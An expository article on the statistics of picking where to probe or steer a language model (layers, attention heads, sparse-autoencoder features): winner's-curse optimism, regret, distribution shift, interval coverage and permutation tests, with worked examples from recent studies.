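# Choosing Where to Intervene in a Neural Network, and How Far the Choice Can Be Trusted

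## What is being chosen, and what would an honest estimate of it be?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of this work involves searching for a place in a network to intervene. A researcher tries dozens or thousands of places, scores each one on a dataset, picks the one with the highest score, and reports that score as evidence that intervening there changes the network's behavior. This score can be wrong for two separate reasons. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true effect, an error statisticians call the winner's curse. An effect measured on one collection of prompts may also be weaker on another.

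Statisticians now use the term "double dipping" for choosing and measuring on the same data. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) trace complaints about it back to the 1940s in *Inference conditional on selection*.

### Sites and interventions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector of numbers, often several thousand of them, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of ways to find and change the working parts of language models, write the update at layer $l$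 as

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + h^l_{\text{attn}}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h^l_{\text{ffn}}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

A site is any place where a researcher can read or change this computation. The coarsest kind is a layer, meaning the whole residual stream at that depth. Inside a layer, the attention block consists of heads that run in parallel, and its output is the sum of theirs, so a researcher can read or change one head separately. Mistral-7B, a small open model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads.

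Features are finer still. On the standard view, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j f_j.$$

Here $f_j$ is the feature, $a_j$ is its activation on the current token, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training penalizes the total activation, so most of the $a_j$ are zero for any one token. Zhang and colleagues say the number of features is usually 16 to 128 times the dimension of $x$.

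Researchers apply four operations to these sites. One is probing, which reads activations without changing them. The researcher trains a simple classifier on the activations at a site, and if the classifier can tell, for example, true statements from false ones, the information is present there in an accessible form. This evidence is correlational, and the network may not use the information. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts probing with activation patching, which can show that a site has a causal role.

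Patching and ablation share one formula. Let $F$ be a number taken from the model's output, such as the probability of a certain next word, and let $o$ be the activation at the site. The effect of putting another value $\tilde o$ in its place is

$$\Delta F(o) = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde o)) - F(o).$$

In ablation, $\tilde o$ is zero or an average value, and in patching it comes from a run on a different input. Zhang and colleagues illustrate patching with a well-known experiment from 2022. A model completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". The experimenters add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" until that answer becomes unlikely. They then restore the original activation at one layer and one token position at a time, and record how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back. Each site requires a separate run of the model.

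Steering adds a vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$. Addition suits the residual stream because the model's own blocks also add their outputs to it. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) points out that an injected vector has the same form as the output of one more block.

### A typical search

A researcher might want to steer a 32-layer model at whichever layer works best. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of search on three models for comparison with a method that needs less computation, and their figures show the usual scale of such a search.

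The researcher begins with contrastive prompts, pairs that differ only in whether the response shows a given behavior. One such behavior is a preference for small immediate rewards. A question offers a quiz now with a \$1 prize or a quiz in a week with a \$2 prize, and each prompt in the pair ends with a different answer letter. From 300 such examples, the researcher computes a steering vector at each of the 32 layers by subtracting the average activation for one answer from the average for the other.

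The researcher then tests each vector by adding it at its own layer while the model answers a fresh set of validation prompts, and counts how often the model gives the answer that shows the behavior. The researcher repeats this at several strengths and keeps the layer and strength with the highest score. Hundia and colleagues skipped the first ten layers and tried five strengths at each of the other 22, which took 110 steered runs per behavior instead of the 160 needed for all 32 layers.

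After choosing a setting, Hundia and colleagues measured it again on separate test prompts and reported the new figure. In the simplest version of the pipeline, the researcher reports the winning validation score instead. Some selection rules use no separate data. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses each layer's steering vector as a classifier on the same dataset that produced the vector, and steers only at layers where its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, exceeds 0.7.

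The effects can be large. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the share of answers that favored the immediate reward rose from 0.24 to 0.98 on the test prompts. But the validation and test sets had only 50 prompts each, and a measured share of 0.80 on 50 prompts has a standard error of almost 0.06. The median gap between the layer picked by the method that uses less compute and the best layer of the full search was 0.04, or two prompts, so the search cannot reliably separate good layers from slightly better ones.

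Studies choose attention heads in the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sets each head to zero in turn on 300 validation examples, ranks the heads by how much the model's uncertainty changes, and keeps the top 100. Tallini and colleagues score all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B by how well a few word-related directions reconstruct each head's output, then keep the 41 or 42 that score more than two standard deviations above the mean.

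For SAE features, the standard recipe is to score every feature by a statistic, such as the difference in its mean activation between contrasting examples, and keep the top $k$ (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*). There are far more candidates here. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) started with between 16,384 and 131,072 features at a single layer, kept the 300 with the strongest contrast, and discarded any whose direction barely changed the model's output. A search can also cover several layers, and the Gemma Scope collection, which Google DeepMind (2024) released for two of its open models, contains more than 30 million features.

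Counting only sites can understate the size of a search, because each setting the researcher varies and then picks by score multiplies the number of candidates. In a second experiment, with free-text answers, Hundia and colleagues compared three ways of extracting the activations that go into a steering vector, and reported all three. Someone who kept only the best would have chosen among 330 candidates, though a description of the method might mention only 22 layers.

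### From the reported score to the effect in use

Let $\mathcal S$ be the candidate set, in which each member $s$ is a site together with its settings. The selection data are a sample from the source distribution $P$, and $\hat\theta(s)$ is the selection score of candidate $s$ on that sample. The winner is

$$\hat s = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal S} \hat\theta(s).$$

Write $\theta_P(s)$ for the true effect on $P$, the score that candidate $s$ would get with unlimited data from $P$. Write $\theta_Q(s)$ for its true effect on the target distribution $Q$, the inputs on which someone will actually use the intervention. A reader of the published result wants to know $\theta_Q(\hat s)$ and sees $\hat\theta(\hat s)$. The gap splits exactly in two:

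$$\hat\theta(\hat s) - \theta_Q(\hat s) = \underbrace{\hat\theta(\hat s) - \theta_P(\hat s)}_{\text{optimism}} + \underbrace{\theta_P(\hat s) - \theta_Q(\hat s)}_{\text{shift}}.$$

Suppose layer 14 has the highest score, 0.80, and its true effect is 0.72 on $P$ and 0.60 on $Q$. The reported score then overstates the effect on $Q$ by 0.20, of which 0.08 is optimism and 0.12 is shift.

Optimism varies from sample to sample, and its average over repeated samples is the selection optimism of the search. That average cannot be negative if each score is unbiased for a candidate fixed in advance. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of how companies pick the best version in online experiments, derives this from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several estimates is at least the maximum of their expected values. Candidates whose scores err upward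 are more likely to win. The size of the exaggeration depends on the number of candidates and the noise. Shift can be positive or negative, and an intervention may work better on $Q$ than on $P$. More data from $P$ will shrink the optimism but cannot bring $P$ closer to $Q$.

The split has a precedent in image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares image classifiers' error on a much-used test set with their error on a newly collected one, and divides the difference into an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap and a generalization gap. The adaptivity gap corresponds to optimism and the distribution gap to shift. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) borrows this scheme and explains that adaptivity arises because developers choose models partly on past test results, which makes the models depend on the test set.

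The generalization gap is sampling noise in the new test set. The equation above omits it because $\theta_Q$ is a true value, but any measurement of $\theta_Q$ includes it. With 10,000 new images, it was at most one percentage point in either direction. With 50 prompts and a measured share of 0.80, the 95% margin is about 11 points, so a single small test on new data can neither confirm nor rule out a moderate shift.

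The equation also assumes that the selection score estimates the effect of the intervention itself. Many searches instead rank sites by a proxy that is easier to compute, such as probe accuracy, and this adds a different kind of error.

### Regret

A researcher can measure a site correctly and still have picked a poor one. Regret is the shortfall of the chosen site from the best candidate:

$$R_P = \max_{s \in \mathcal S} \theta_P(s) - \theta_P(\hat s),$$

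and $R_Q$ is the same with $Q$ in place of $P$. If layer 18 in the example has a true effect of 0.75 on $P$ and 0.70 on $Q$, choosing layer 14 costs 0.03 on $P$ and 0.10 on $Q$. Remeasuring layer 14 more carefully changes neither number. Regret depends only on which candidate wins, as Berman and colleagues note, and the estimate attached to it is irrelevant.

They connect regret to the winner's curse through an identity. The selective winner's curse is the reported score minus the true mean of the chosen option, here 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. The global winner's curse is the reported score minus the true mean of the best option, here 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. The difference between them is the regret, 0.03. Since the global curse is nonnegative on average when scores are unbiased, the average regret on $P$ cannot exceed the selection optimism. This limit does not apply to regret on $Q$, because a site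 that is nearly the best on $P$ may be among the worst on $Q$.

Regret is hard to observe because nobody knows the true best candidate. Hundia and colleagues approximate it by measuring how much of the best available gain a shortcut recovers. Their low-compute geometric rule recovered a median of 83% when it picked one layer, and 97% when it proposed three and validation data were used to choose among them. However, the "best" layer here is the one that scored highest on 50 validation prompts, so it may not be the true best either.

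To look for better choices directly, Liu and colleagues kept the 50 highest-ranked features, drew another 50 at random from the next 100, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the mixed sets steered better than the regular top 100. A few of 32 noisy runs could do so by luck, so the result suggests regret but does not measure it.

"Regret" is also used in another sense in the statistical literature. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures regret on observed scores, so picking the top scorers has zero regret by definition. Picking the top scorer can still have high regret under the definition above, which compares true effects.

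### Honest estimates

An estimate is honest if its stated error holds for the site actually chosen, taking the search into account. In the simplest version, a point estimate $\tilde\theta$ must be unbiased, which means that $\tilde\theta - \theta_P(\hat s)$ averages zero over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the search. The winning score is biased. But unbiasedness is not always the best goal. Berman and colleagues point out that corrections which remove bias tend to add variance, so a corrected estimate can be farther from the truth in a typical case than the naive one. They therefore also judge methods by mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, and find that a method that does well by one standard may do badly by another. An honest estimate may keep some bias as long as its stated error includes it.

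For an interval, the stated property is coverage, the probability that the interval contains the true value. Neufeld and colleagues simulated putting an ordinary 90% interval around the highest of a set of estimates. The interval contained the selected candidate's true value in 89% of datasets when the signal was strong, because the highest estimate nearly always belonged to the right candidate, but in fewer than 1% when there was no signal.

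Repairing this requires a decision about which probability should be 90%. Averaged coverage, which statisticians call marginal or unconditional, counts over all the searches that might have happened:

$$\Pr\big(\theta_P(\hat s) \in C\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Conditional coverage must hold separately for each site that could win:

$$\Pr\big(\theta_P(\hat s) \in C \mid \hat s = s\big) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } s.$$

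Conditional coverage implies averaged coverage, since an average of numbers that are all at least 90% is at least 90%. Neufeld and colleagues give an example where the converse fails. One candidate has a true mean of 4, all the others have a true mean of 0, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. They compared ordinary 90% intervals with Bonferroni intervals, which are wide enough that every candidate's interval contains its true mean in at least 90% of datasets.

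| Share of intervals containing the winner's true value | Ordinary | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 85.2% | 98.3% |
| Datasets in which the truly best candidate won | 93.6% | 100% |
| Datasets in which another candidate won | 0% | 81.1% |

The figures imply that a wrong candidate won about 9% of the time. To win, it had to beat a rival whose true mean was 4, and an ordinary interval around a score that high does not reach down to 0. The Bonferroni interval's average coverage is above its nominal level, but it covers the true mean too rarely in exactly the cases where the choice was bad. Neufeld and colleagues write that an analyst in that position is wrong both about which candidate is best and about the chosen candidate's mean.

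The right guarantee depends on the question. Bakshi and colleagues give the example of a drug that wins a clinical trial. A claim about that particular drug needs conditional coverage, while a claim about whichever treatment wins may need only average coverage. Similarly, a developer about to deploy a steering vector at layer 14 needs an interval that holds given that the search selected layer 14. Average coverage is enough for someone assessing a search method across hundreds of behaviors. When a search keeps 100 heads instead of one site, the choice is also between coverage for each head and coverage for an average share of the heads.

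Intervals with conditional coverage can be so wide that they exclude almost nothing, especially when the runner-up scored almost as high. Neufeld and colleagues favor the conditional guarantee but accept that the averaged one is sometimes more realistic. Both guarantees concern only $\theta_P$. If the effect shifts between $P$ and $Q$ by more than the width of the interval, an interval with perfect conditional coverage on $P$ can miss the effect on $Q$ almost every time.

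## How much does picking the highest score exaggerate the effect?

The expected exaggeration depends on the number of candidates, the noise in each score, and how much the candidates' true effects differ. If the noise and the true effects are both normally distributed, one formula combines all three.

### The formula

Number the candidates from 1 to $K$. Their true effects $\theta_k$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $t$, and each score adds independent noise $\varepsilon_k$ with standard deviation $s$:

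$$\hat\theta_k = \theta_k + \varepsilon_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = t^2 + s^2, \qquad h^2 = \frac{t^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. If $h^2$ is 0.8, a candidate that scores 0.10 above the average is truly about 0.08 above it, and the other 0.02 is luck. In general, the expected luck in a score is $(1-h^2)(\hat\theta_k - \mu)$. This also holds for the winner, because once its own score is known, the other scores add no information about its luck.

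The winner's score lies $\sigma\kappa$ above $\mu$ on average, where $\kappa$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying this distance by the share that is luck gives the selection optimism:

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat\theta_{\hat k} - \theta_{\hat k}\big] = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\kappa = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}\,\kappa.$$

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same expression for language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best score. To find $\kappa$ for any $K$, one can evaluate an integral that appears in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022):

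$$\kappa = K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The result is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16, 2.07 for 32, 3.25 for 1,024 and about 4.0 for 16,384, the size of a small sparse autoencoder.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers and measures its AUROC with a standard error of 0.03, which is roughly the error for a true AUROC of 0.8 measured on 100 positive and 100 negative examples. If all the layers are equally good, the highest score exceeds that layer's true AUROC by 0.03 × 2.07 = 0.062 on average, where 2.07 is the expected maximum of 32 independent standard normal draws. Now suppose the true AUROCs differ across layers with a standard deviation of $t = 0.06$. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.067$, and real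 differences between layers account for $h^2 = 0.8$ of their variance. The average excess falls to 0.2 × 0.067 × 2.07 = 0.028.

| Expected excess with $s = 0.03$ | 32 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All equally good ($t = 0$) | 0.062 | 0.097 |
| True effects differ ($t = 0.06$) | 0.028 | 0.044 |

Real differences between layers reduce the excess because a good layer can get the highest score without much luck. They also make regret possible, because the chosen layer may be worse than the best one. In the 32-layer example with $t = 0.06$, the best layer is on average 0.124 better than the mean and the chosen layer is 0.111 better, so the regret is 0.013. The reported score exceeds even the best layer's true value by 0.015.

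Noise affects the excess more than the number of candidates does. Going from 32 to 1,024 candidates raises the excess by 57%, and doubling it from its value at 32 would take more than 30,000 candidates. When the candidates are equally good, cutting the data to a quarter doubles the excess, because it doubles $s$. A search that keeps many sites exaggerates their average less. For the top 100 of 1,024 heads, the average of the 100 highest draws, about 1.8, replaces $\kappa$, which is 3.25.

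Even with one candidate, a researcher who reports only successes can exaggerate the effect. Hu and Tang consider a change whose true effect is one standard error of its score below zero. The score is unbiased over all trials, but in trials where it is positive, it overstates the effect by an average of 1.53 standard errors, or 0.046 if the standard error is 0.03.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula can understate the excess when many candidates have almost no chance of scoring highest. Suppose 12 of the 32 layers are equally good and the other 20 are worse by 0.12. The overall spread is then about 0.06, so the formula again gives 0.028. But the worse layers almost never score highest, so the choice is effectively among the 12 equal layers, for which $\kappa$ is 1.63, and the excess is about 0.049. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (Tan, Simon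 and Witten, 2014) proves the general result that when true effects fall into two groups that lie far apart, the bias of the top scores depends only on the candidates in the upper group.

Hu and Tang scored each proposed instruction on 600 held-out questions, split into a small selection set and a larger checking set. They picked the instruction in each batch of four that scored best on the selection set, then measured its lead over the batch average on both sets. The normal model predicted the ratio of the two leads with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings. Its predictions were too favorable where a few very bad rewrites widened the spread of true effects. Using the actual distribution of effects cut the average error to 0.034. With 16 selection questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real.

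For noise that is not normal, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove a limit that holds for any distribution. If the scores are unbiased and their errors independent, the expected excess is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{2K}}\,\sqrt{V},$$

where $V$ is the sum of the noise variances of all candidates. For 32 layers with $s = 0.03$, this gives 0.118, nearly twice the normal value for equally good layers. For 1,024 candidates it gives 0.68, which is useless for AUROC, since chance and perfection are only 0.5 apart. The limit is therefore informative for layer sweeps but not for searches over heads or features.

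The normal formula can also overestimate the exaggeration, especially near the top of a scale. A classifier that is right 97% of the time has little room to score higher by luck. In three pools of small classifiers whose accuracy always exceeded 95%, Viakhirev and colleagues scored eight candidates on eight separate items each. The winner's score exceeded the best candidate's true accuracy by 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points, while a normal model predicted 7.6 to 7.9.

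### Noise that candidates share

Researchers usually score every layer on the same prompts. If those prompts happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and no layer gains an advantage. One can write the noise as a shared part plus a part specific to each candidate:

$$\varepsilon_k = c + \eta_k, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(c) = r s^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\eta_k) = (1-r)s^2,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the errors of any two candidates. The shared part $c$ cannot change which candidate wins, and it averages zero over repeated samples. Only $\eta_k$ contributes to optimism, so $(1-r)s^2$ replaces $s^2$ in the formula:

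$$\mathbb E\big[\hat\theta_{\hat k} - \theta_{\hat k}\big] = \frac{(1-r)s^2}{\sqrt{t^2+(1-r)s^2}}\,\kappa.$$

When all the candidates are equally good, the bias is $\sqrt{1-r}\,s\kappa$, which is the earlier result times $\sqrt{1-r}$. Tan and colleagues, who studied gene selection from expression data, prove this and show that equally correlated noise always produces the same bias as independent noise with the smaller variance $(1-r)s^2$.

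With $r = 0.75$, the excess for 32 equally good layers falls from 0.062 to 0.031. For layers with $t = 0.06$, it falls by a larger proportion, from 0.028 to 0.0075. Quadrupling the data would reduce the excess by the same amount, and would also shrink the shared error, which correlation does not reduce. In this example, the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.026, so a single reported score can be well above or below the true effect even when the average excess is tiny.

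Neighboring layers probably share much of their noise, since only one layer's additions to the residual stream separate them. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) compared the distances between demographic groups' activations across layers of Mistral-7B. The distances at layers 1 and 2 correlated at 0.90 with each other, and both correlated at 0.78 with those at layer 11. Similar activations should lead to similar errors on the same prompts, although Robbani did not measure the errors.

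Viakhirev and colleagues measured the benefit of shared test items directly. They ran one 7-billion-parameter language model in eight configurations, which differed in sampling temperature, whether the prompt contained worked examples, and whether the model reasoned before answering. They then used its recorded answers to 4,000 exam questions to simulate choosing among the configurations with a budget of 64 scored items. In one design, all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions. In the other, each answered its own eight.

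Viakhirev and colleagues measure optimism by the global winner's curse. Adding the regret to it gives the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its own true accuracy. That excess was 3.5 percentage points when candidates shared questions and 21.4 when they had separate ones. Sharing also reduced the regret from 2.5 points to 0.4. Across all the pools and budgets tried, the global winner's curse was typically 4.9 times as large with separate questions. Part of this gap arises because sharing lets every candidate answer all the questions in the budget, and the rest arises because errors cancel when candidates that share questions are compared.

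### A search through 1,089 locations

Robbani's main experiment was a much larger search, and its results show how far a winning score can fall on held-out data. The experiment tested whether a language model represents demographic groups in a way that matches how their opinions differ. Robbani used 15 waves of the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey, and formed 169 groups by combining two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18 to 29 and Democrat. The groups belong to six attribute pairs. For every two groups within the same attribute pair, Robbani computed the average distance between their answer distributions over up to 300 questions.

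Robbani obtained the matching distances inside Mistral-7B by describing each group in a short prompt and recording activations at the last token. The search covered 33 points in the residual stream, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward outputs. The selection score at each location was the rank correlation between the model's distances and the survey's. It is 1 if both place the pairs of groups in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Robbani used four prompt wordings, and also averaged the activations they produced, to guard against results that depend on one phrasing.

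The best head scored between 0.45 and 0.74, depending on the attribute pair. Robbani used two methods to estimate how well a head chosen this way scores on data not used to choose it. The first was to choose a head using three prompt wordings and score it on the fourth. The second was to choose a head using a random half of the groups and score it on the other half, repeating this 200 times.

| Attribute pair | Groups | Best head's selection score | Held-out estimates |
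|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 18 | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 33 | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 30 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 28 | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 30 | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 30 | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

The scores fell by 0.05 to 0.24 on held-out data. For the three pairs that include race, the held-out estimates exclude a few groups with missing distances. Without those groups, the selection scores are 0.02 to 0.04 higher, so the true drops for these pairs are slightly larger than the table shows.

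The drop mixes optimism with some regret and some distribution shift, and Robbani's data do not separate them. A new prompt wording is a small shift, and a score from one wording misses the benefit of averaging several. Choosing from half the groups makes the choice noisier, so the selected head may be worse than the one a full search would find.

To measure how high the best score gets by chance, Robbani shuffled the group labels in the survey data, which destroys any real match, and recorded the highest score among the 1,024 heads. Over 2,000 shuffles, the average highest score was between 0.21 and 0.32, depending on the attribute pair, and the 95th percentile was between 0.34 and 0.46. All six highest scores with the real labels exceeded that percentile. But for race and religion, the held-out estimates of 0.21 to 0.32 are no higher than the average highest score with shuffled labels.

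The winning head also varied between splits. For religion and party, head 16 in layer 11 won on all the data, and it won in 87 of the 200 random splits. For race and religion, no head won more than 22 times.

Searching more sites of one kind than another can also distort comparisons between them. Chance inflates the best score among 1,024 heads more than the best among 33 residual-stream points. For age and party, heads had a selection score of 0.74 and the residual stream 0.51, a lead of 0.23. The lead was 0.13 when Robbani evaluated both with the same held-out procedure. It shrank in five of the six attribute pairs, but heads stayed ahead in all six.

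Robbani repeated the search on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 1,152 heads and comes from another model family. On held-out wordings, the best head's score fell from 0.78 to 0.49 for age and party, but only from 0.57 to 0.56 for religion and party. The amount by which the same kind of search inflates the best score can therefore vary widely between questions.

### Searches with little optimism

Several probing studies have found that picking the highest score causes almost no exaggeration. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) studied where language models represent the spelling of words. They trained linear probes at 12 evenly spaced layers of 16 models, on 11 tasks such as naming a word's last letter, with about 800 examples per task. They divided the examples into three folds so that no word appeared in both training and test data. For each fold,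 they chose the layer with the highest accuracy on the other two folds.

The highest accuracy over all layers exceeded the accuracy at layers chosen this way by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. These are averages over models, so the gap may be larger for individual models. Acharya and colleagues also point out that choosing the layer is not fully separate from testing it, because the accuracies that determine the layer for one fold come from probes trained partly on that fold. The reported gaps could therefore understate the exaggeration.

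*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for activations that distinguish correct from incorrect answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions. It compared ordinary cross-validation with nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop makes the choices and an outer loop measures the result. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC 0.005 higher than nested cross-validation for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower for GPT-2-Large. The paper concludes that selection did not inflate its results.

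The comparison can't show how much picking the highest score exaggerates the effect, because the ordinary figure came from a fixed choice of eight dimensions, not from a search. The main text says the inner loop chose both a layer and a number of dimensions for the probe, but the appendix lists only a search over ten numbers of dimensions. For GPT-2-Large, the probe does better with five dimensions (0.786) than with eight (0.761), and the inner loop could pick five, which explains the negative difference. The results also varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between folds.

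*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) checks more directly for optimistic bias in a detector of false statements that selects and combines several layers. Using nested cross-validation, it estimates the bias at 0.010 or less.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) argues that the exaggeration must be small because the top three layers of each tested model score within 0.015 of one another. This suggests that the noise specific to each layer is small, since independent noise would usually push the top scores further apart, but it doesn't rule out an error that all the layers share. In the same paper, the chosen layers scored lower on a separate test split for nine of 12 models, and the average change, whether up or down, was 4.3%.

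### Why the results differ

The number of candidates explains only part of the contrast. Going from 12 layers to 1,024 heads doubles $\kappa$, from 1.63 to 3.25, but the drops Robbani found are often more than ten times as large as those Acharya and colleagues found.

Noise probably accounts for more. An accuracy of 0.8 measured on 800 examples has a standard error of 0.014. The noise in Robbani's scores was much larger, and we can estimate it roughly from the shuffled data. If the best of 1,024 worthless heads scores at least 0.21 on average, a single head's score must have a standard deviation of at least 0.21 / 3.25 = 0.065, and more if the heads share noise. The standard deviation would be only 0.048 if the 435 pairs were independent, but they are formed from just 30 groups. Each group appears in 29 pairs, so one unusual group disturbs many distances at once.

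The same problem arose when Robbani patched the heads of each layer in turn to see whether the model's answers changed. The experiment had 240 test items per attribute pair, but they came from only 12 pairs of groups. For race and ideology, after correction for the search across 32 layers, the best layer had a p-value of 0.0005 if the items were treated as independent. The p-value rose to 0.066 when the analysis used the 12 pairs as the unit instead.

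For the spelling probes, the formula gives an excess of 0.014 × 1.63 = 0.023 if the layers are equally good and their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors would halve this to 0.012. The measured range of 0.001 to 0.019 is consistent with that, but Acharya and colleagues do not report how strongly the errors correlate. Real differences between layers would lower the excess further, as would accuracies near 1, which their largest models reach on some tasks.

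The error can be large even when there are few candidates. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed the successive stages of six networks that process recordings of brain activity, including 12 stages in their own network. Choosing the stage by its test score gave a result 0.034 higher on average than choosing it on validation data, and 0.191 higher in the worst case. This gap includes both the exaggeration from picking the highest test score and any loss from choosing a worse stage on the validation data. Small samples may be the cause, since one of the benchmarks has 159 five-second test windows from only four people.

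These explanations for the contrast are inferences, because the probing studies differ in many ways and none of them varied the number of candidates, the sample size and the shared error separately. Hu and Tang tested the effect of sample size more directly by varying only the number of selection questions. After many rounds of rewriting and selection on the same questions, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

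## Could a search through pure noise have found a site this good?

A site with an inflated score may still have a real effect. To check, a researcher can work out how high the best score would be if no site had any effect, and compare the actual best score with that. Robbani's comparison with shuffled survey data is an example of this method, called a permutation test. The test works only if the researcher repeats the whole search after every shuffle.

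### Repeating the search

Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers to tell true statements from false ones, and reports the highest AUROC, $T_{\text{obs}}$. The null hypothesis is that the activations carry no information about the labels. To see what the search would produce in that case, the researcher shuffles the labels among the statements, retrains all 32 probes, and records the highest AUROC, whichever layer it comes from. Doing this $B$ times gives the maxima $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and the p-value is

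$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the real labeling as one of the possible arrangements. It also keeps $p$ from falling below $1/(B+1)$, so the smallest possible value with 99 shuffles is 0.01.

The test requires exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, every reassignment of the labels must be as likely as the real one. The real labeling is then one of $B+1$ equally likely arrangements, and its maximum has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) gives this argument for health studies based on wearable sensors. The argument holds however complex the search is, as long as the researcher treats the real and shuffled labels identically, including when tuning settings and dividing the data into folds.

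Picking the winning layer first, then shuffling the labels and retraining only that layer's probe, biases the test because it compares the best of 32 scores with the typical score of one probe. Alve simulated studies of 40 people whose sensor data had no relation to their health, and counted how often each version of the test wrongly found an effect at the 5% level.

| Candidates searched | Shuffling after the choice | Repeating the search |
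|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24.0% | 4.0% |

With one candidate there is nothing to choose, so the two versions are the same. Each rate comes from only 25 to 30 simulated studies, so the exact values are uncertain. The 24% is six studies out of 25, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 45%, and the 4% is one study. The cause of the difference is still clear. With eight candidates, repeating the search raised the 95th percentile of the null AUROC from 0.667 to 0.719, so the shortcut's threshold is about 0.05 too low.

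The repeated search should also include easily overlooked choices, such as which measure and cutoff to use. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that four heads picked by ablation in a Gemma model all ranked among the top 38 of 192 heads on a measure of text copying. Shuffling that measure among the heads gave a p-value of 0.0013. The p-value rose to 0.0133 when each shuffle could use the best of three measures and the best of three cutoffs. Researchers can repeat only the choices that were recorded. As Alve points out, the test also does not correct for decisions made after seeing earlier results, which require a plan fixed in advance or new data.

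Repeating a search can take a lot of computation. With 25 sets of activations, five folds and 1,000 shuffles, that means training 125,000 probes. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, avoids this with ridge regression. The predictions of a ridge probe are a fixed matrix times the labels. The researcher computes that matrix once per layer, after which each shuffle takes one multiplication, so the test runs in seconds on a laptop. This shortcut does not work for logistic regression.

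### What to shuffle

Exchangeability often fails for single data points but holds for groups of them. Alve's simulated participants each contributed 8 to 30 stretches of sensor data. A test that treated every stretch as independent found a nonexistent effect in 70% to 80% of studies. Shuffling the labels of whole participants cut that to between 2.5% and 10%. The same applies to prompts written from one template and to Robbani's 240 test items, which come from 12 pairs of groups.

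A search across layers must also use the same shuffle at every layer, because neighboring layers share noise. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest of 48 blocks in a protein-structure model at which a probe could find the parts of a protein that bind other molecules. They required the probe's score to exceed a 5% threshold at several blocks in a row. They shuffled labels within each protein, which preserved its number of binding sites, and used the same shuffle at all blocks.

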